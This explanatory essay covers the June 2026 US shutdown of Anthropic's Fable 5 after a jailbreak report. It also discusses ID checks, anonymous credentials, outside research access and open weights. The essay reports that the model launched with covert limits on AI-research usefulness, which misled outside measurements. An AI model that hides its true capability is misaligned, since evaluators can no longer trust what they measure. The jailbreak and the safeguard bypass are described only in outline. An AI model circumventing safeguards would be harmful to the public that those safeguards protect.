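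On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, contacted officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials too. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

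In a formal order that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

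#### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no details of the evidence.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak,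 but it couldn't establish the basis for their suspicion. Anthropic said nobody had raised the suspicion with the company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

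#### Anthropic's answer and the security leaders' protest

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered only minor, known flaws. It wrote that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the most worrying item in Amazon's report, code showing how to exploit one flaw. All eight models it tried could, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

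Anthropic ran that test itself, and the government published no assessment to compare with it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the researchers had only asked what any defender would ask. If she and Anthropic are right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could use the other models. Officials might still have worried that a technique that had exposed small flaws would soon expose large ones.

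Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 40 people, including security leaders from Sophos and Nvidia, had signed by Sunday evening, and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could demonstrate a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn those demonstrations into fully automatic attacks.

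In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A legal-technology company that used Fable 5 sued the government, claiming "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

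#### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, and to their foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

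The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks proactively and to give government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards. It had also trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the model refused defenders more often than it had before they lost access.

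OpenAI faced a milder version of the same thing. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 government-approved organisations, which it didn't name. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limits ended in early July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied having given OpenAI permission, saying the company had never needed any.

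#### A gate that a government can close

The legal basis for the June order was new. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export, so long as the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The firm also notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Anthropic complied with the order the same night, so no court had to rule on its legal basis before it took effect.

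Anthropic could carry out such a fast shutdown because it controls its servers, and a government can use that control too by pressuring one company. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Kessler made the voluntary scheme sound less voluntary when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

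### What identity checks collect

If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Such controls could extend ID checks from security specialists to everyone who uses a chatbot.

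A photograph of a passport shows the holder's name, date of birth, nationality and document number. A live selfie adds a record of the person's face, which can't be changed after a leak the way a password can. Companies often hire a contractor to check these, as OpenAI does with Persona, so the applicant must trust two organisations. Contractors suffer breaches too, and the group that got into Mythos Preview reportedly used data exposed in the breach at Mercor.

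The provider may also be able to connect the passport to the account's prompts. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers, and a court or government could demand both sets of records. Providers can fairly reply that verified identities help them keep banned users out and give the police somebody to look for. They can also argue that only people who want the riskiest capabilities have to supply ID, though that argument has been weaker since April, when Anthropic began asking some ordinary customers for it.

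### Proving one fact without giving a name

A provider can check that someone is a qualified security tester without knowing who she is. A professional body could check her passport and certificates once, then give her a digital token that proves only that she is qualified. One way to do this is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s.

The professional body publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. In all the arithmetic, only the remainder after dividing by *N* is kept.

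1. The tester's software picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the body *m* × *rᵉ*.
2. The body checks her documents, raises what it received to the power *d*, and returns the result, which equals *mᵈ* × *r*.
3. Her software divides by *r*. This leaves *mᵈ*, the body's signature on a token it has never seen.
4. She gives the AI provider *m* and *mᵈ*. The provider raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the answer is *m*.

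Suppose *N* is 33, *e* is 3, *d* is 7, the token is 5 and the random number is 2. The software calculates 5 × 2³, which is 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The body returns 28, which the software halves to get 14. The provider calculates 14³, which is 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the same as the token. The body has seen 7 and 28, while the provider has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't tell from these numbers which tester holds which token. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token first to prevent forgery.

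With such a system, the AI company would hold no passports for a thief to steal, and the professional body wouldn't learn which AI services its members use. The tester's payment card, network address or prompts might still identify her. Like a passport, the token wouldn't prove her intentions, and she could sell it with less fear of being traced.

Bans are also hard to enforce, because a banned tester could come back with a fresh token. More elaborate credentials solve this by giving each person one fixed pseudonym per service, so the provider would recognise a returning tester but couldn't match her to accounts elsewhere. The provider still couldn't give the police her name. The professional body could keep a way to reveal it under a court order, but that would recreate a record for someone to steal or abuse. Anonymous credentials are therefore better suited to everyday defensive work than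 to authorising tests of power grids. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme appears to accept them yet.

### Studying a model from outside

Researchers outside the company can send prompts to a hosted model, but they usually can't examine its internal calculations or compare it with a version that has no safeguards. They also may not know about limits the company has placed on the model. Fable 5, for example, launched with hidden limits on its usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic dropped the policy the next day, after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anyone who measured the model's research ability before then could have mistaken the limits for the model's own weaknesses.

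In 2026, AI companies still largely decided who could study their models in depth. OpenAI picks the members of its network of outside testers and can assign each job to particular people, some of whom take part for only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI also has a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic has a policy on good-faith security research, and in June it opened a scheme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. Government evaluators get more access and support. In its June commitments, Anthropic promised them early access to models and safeguards, computing power and help from its technical staff, but it listed no equivalent for academics.

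Proposals for deeper access would let approved researchers run their own code on the model, examine its internals and fine-tune it on the provider's servers. The provider could limit how much data the researchers take away, as RAND suggested. Other proposals call for a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue or ban people for testing in good faith. An independent body could choose the researchers, so that a company couldn't favour friendly ones.

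Providers reasonably worry about security, since each additional person with deep access could leak something or lose a login. But a researcher who examines the model on the provider's servers doesn't need a copy of the weights. The larger obstacle may be that no provider has to offer such access.

Open-weight models avoid the problem. Hossain and colleagues didn't need permission to attack 21 of them and publish the results. Outsiders know much less about how well the leading hosted models would withstand the same attacks.

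### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights want users to control the technology they depend on. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the June shutdown by comparing AI to electricity and warning that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". According to the MP Al Carns, British hospitals were using Fable 5 when it was shut down. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost access that night, and could have kept its patients' records in the building.

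Open weights also spread power, because no company or official decides which security firms get ahead. Users don't have to show a passport either. Supporters of open weights add that restricting American models helps Chinese developers. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) summarises one version of this complaint, that the order disarmed defenders while a Chinese company filled the gap with GLM-5.2.

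Self-hosting the largest models requires expensive hardware, and users who can't train a model themselves still depend on a developer to publish one.

The main argument against open weights for the most dangerous capabilities is that a developer can't take them back after release, whereas a provider can loosen overly strict access controls later. Supporters of openness can answer that one more release adds little danger when attackers already have capable models. That answer is more convincing for hacking than for biology, where defences take much longer to improve.

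Few people who want to host their own model need it to know how to make a virus more dangerous. A developer could filter that knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and publish the resulting model. A hospital could then run the model without depending on the developer, while the few virologists who need the missing knowledge would still have to go through a gate.
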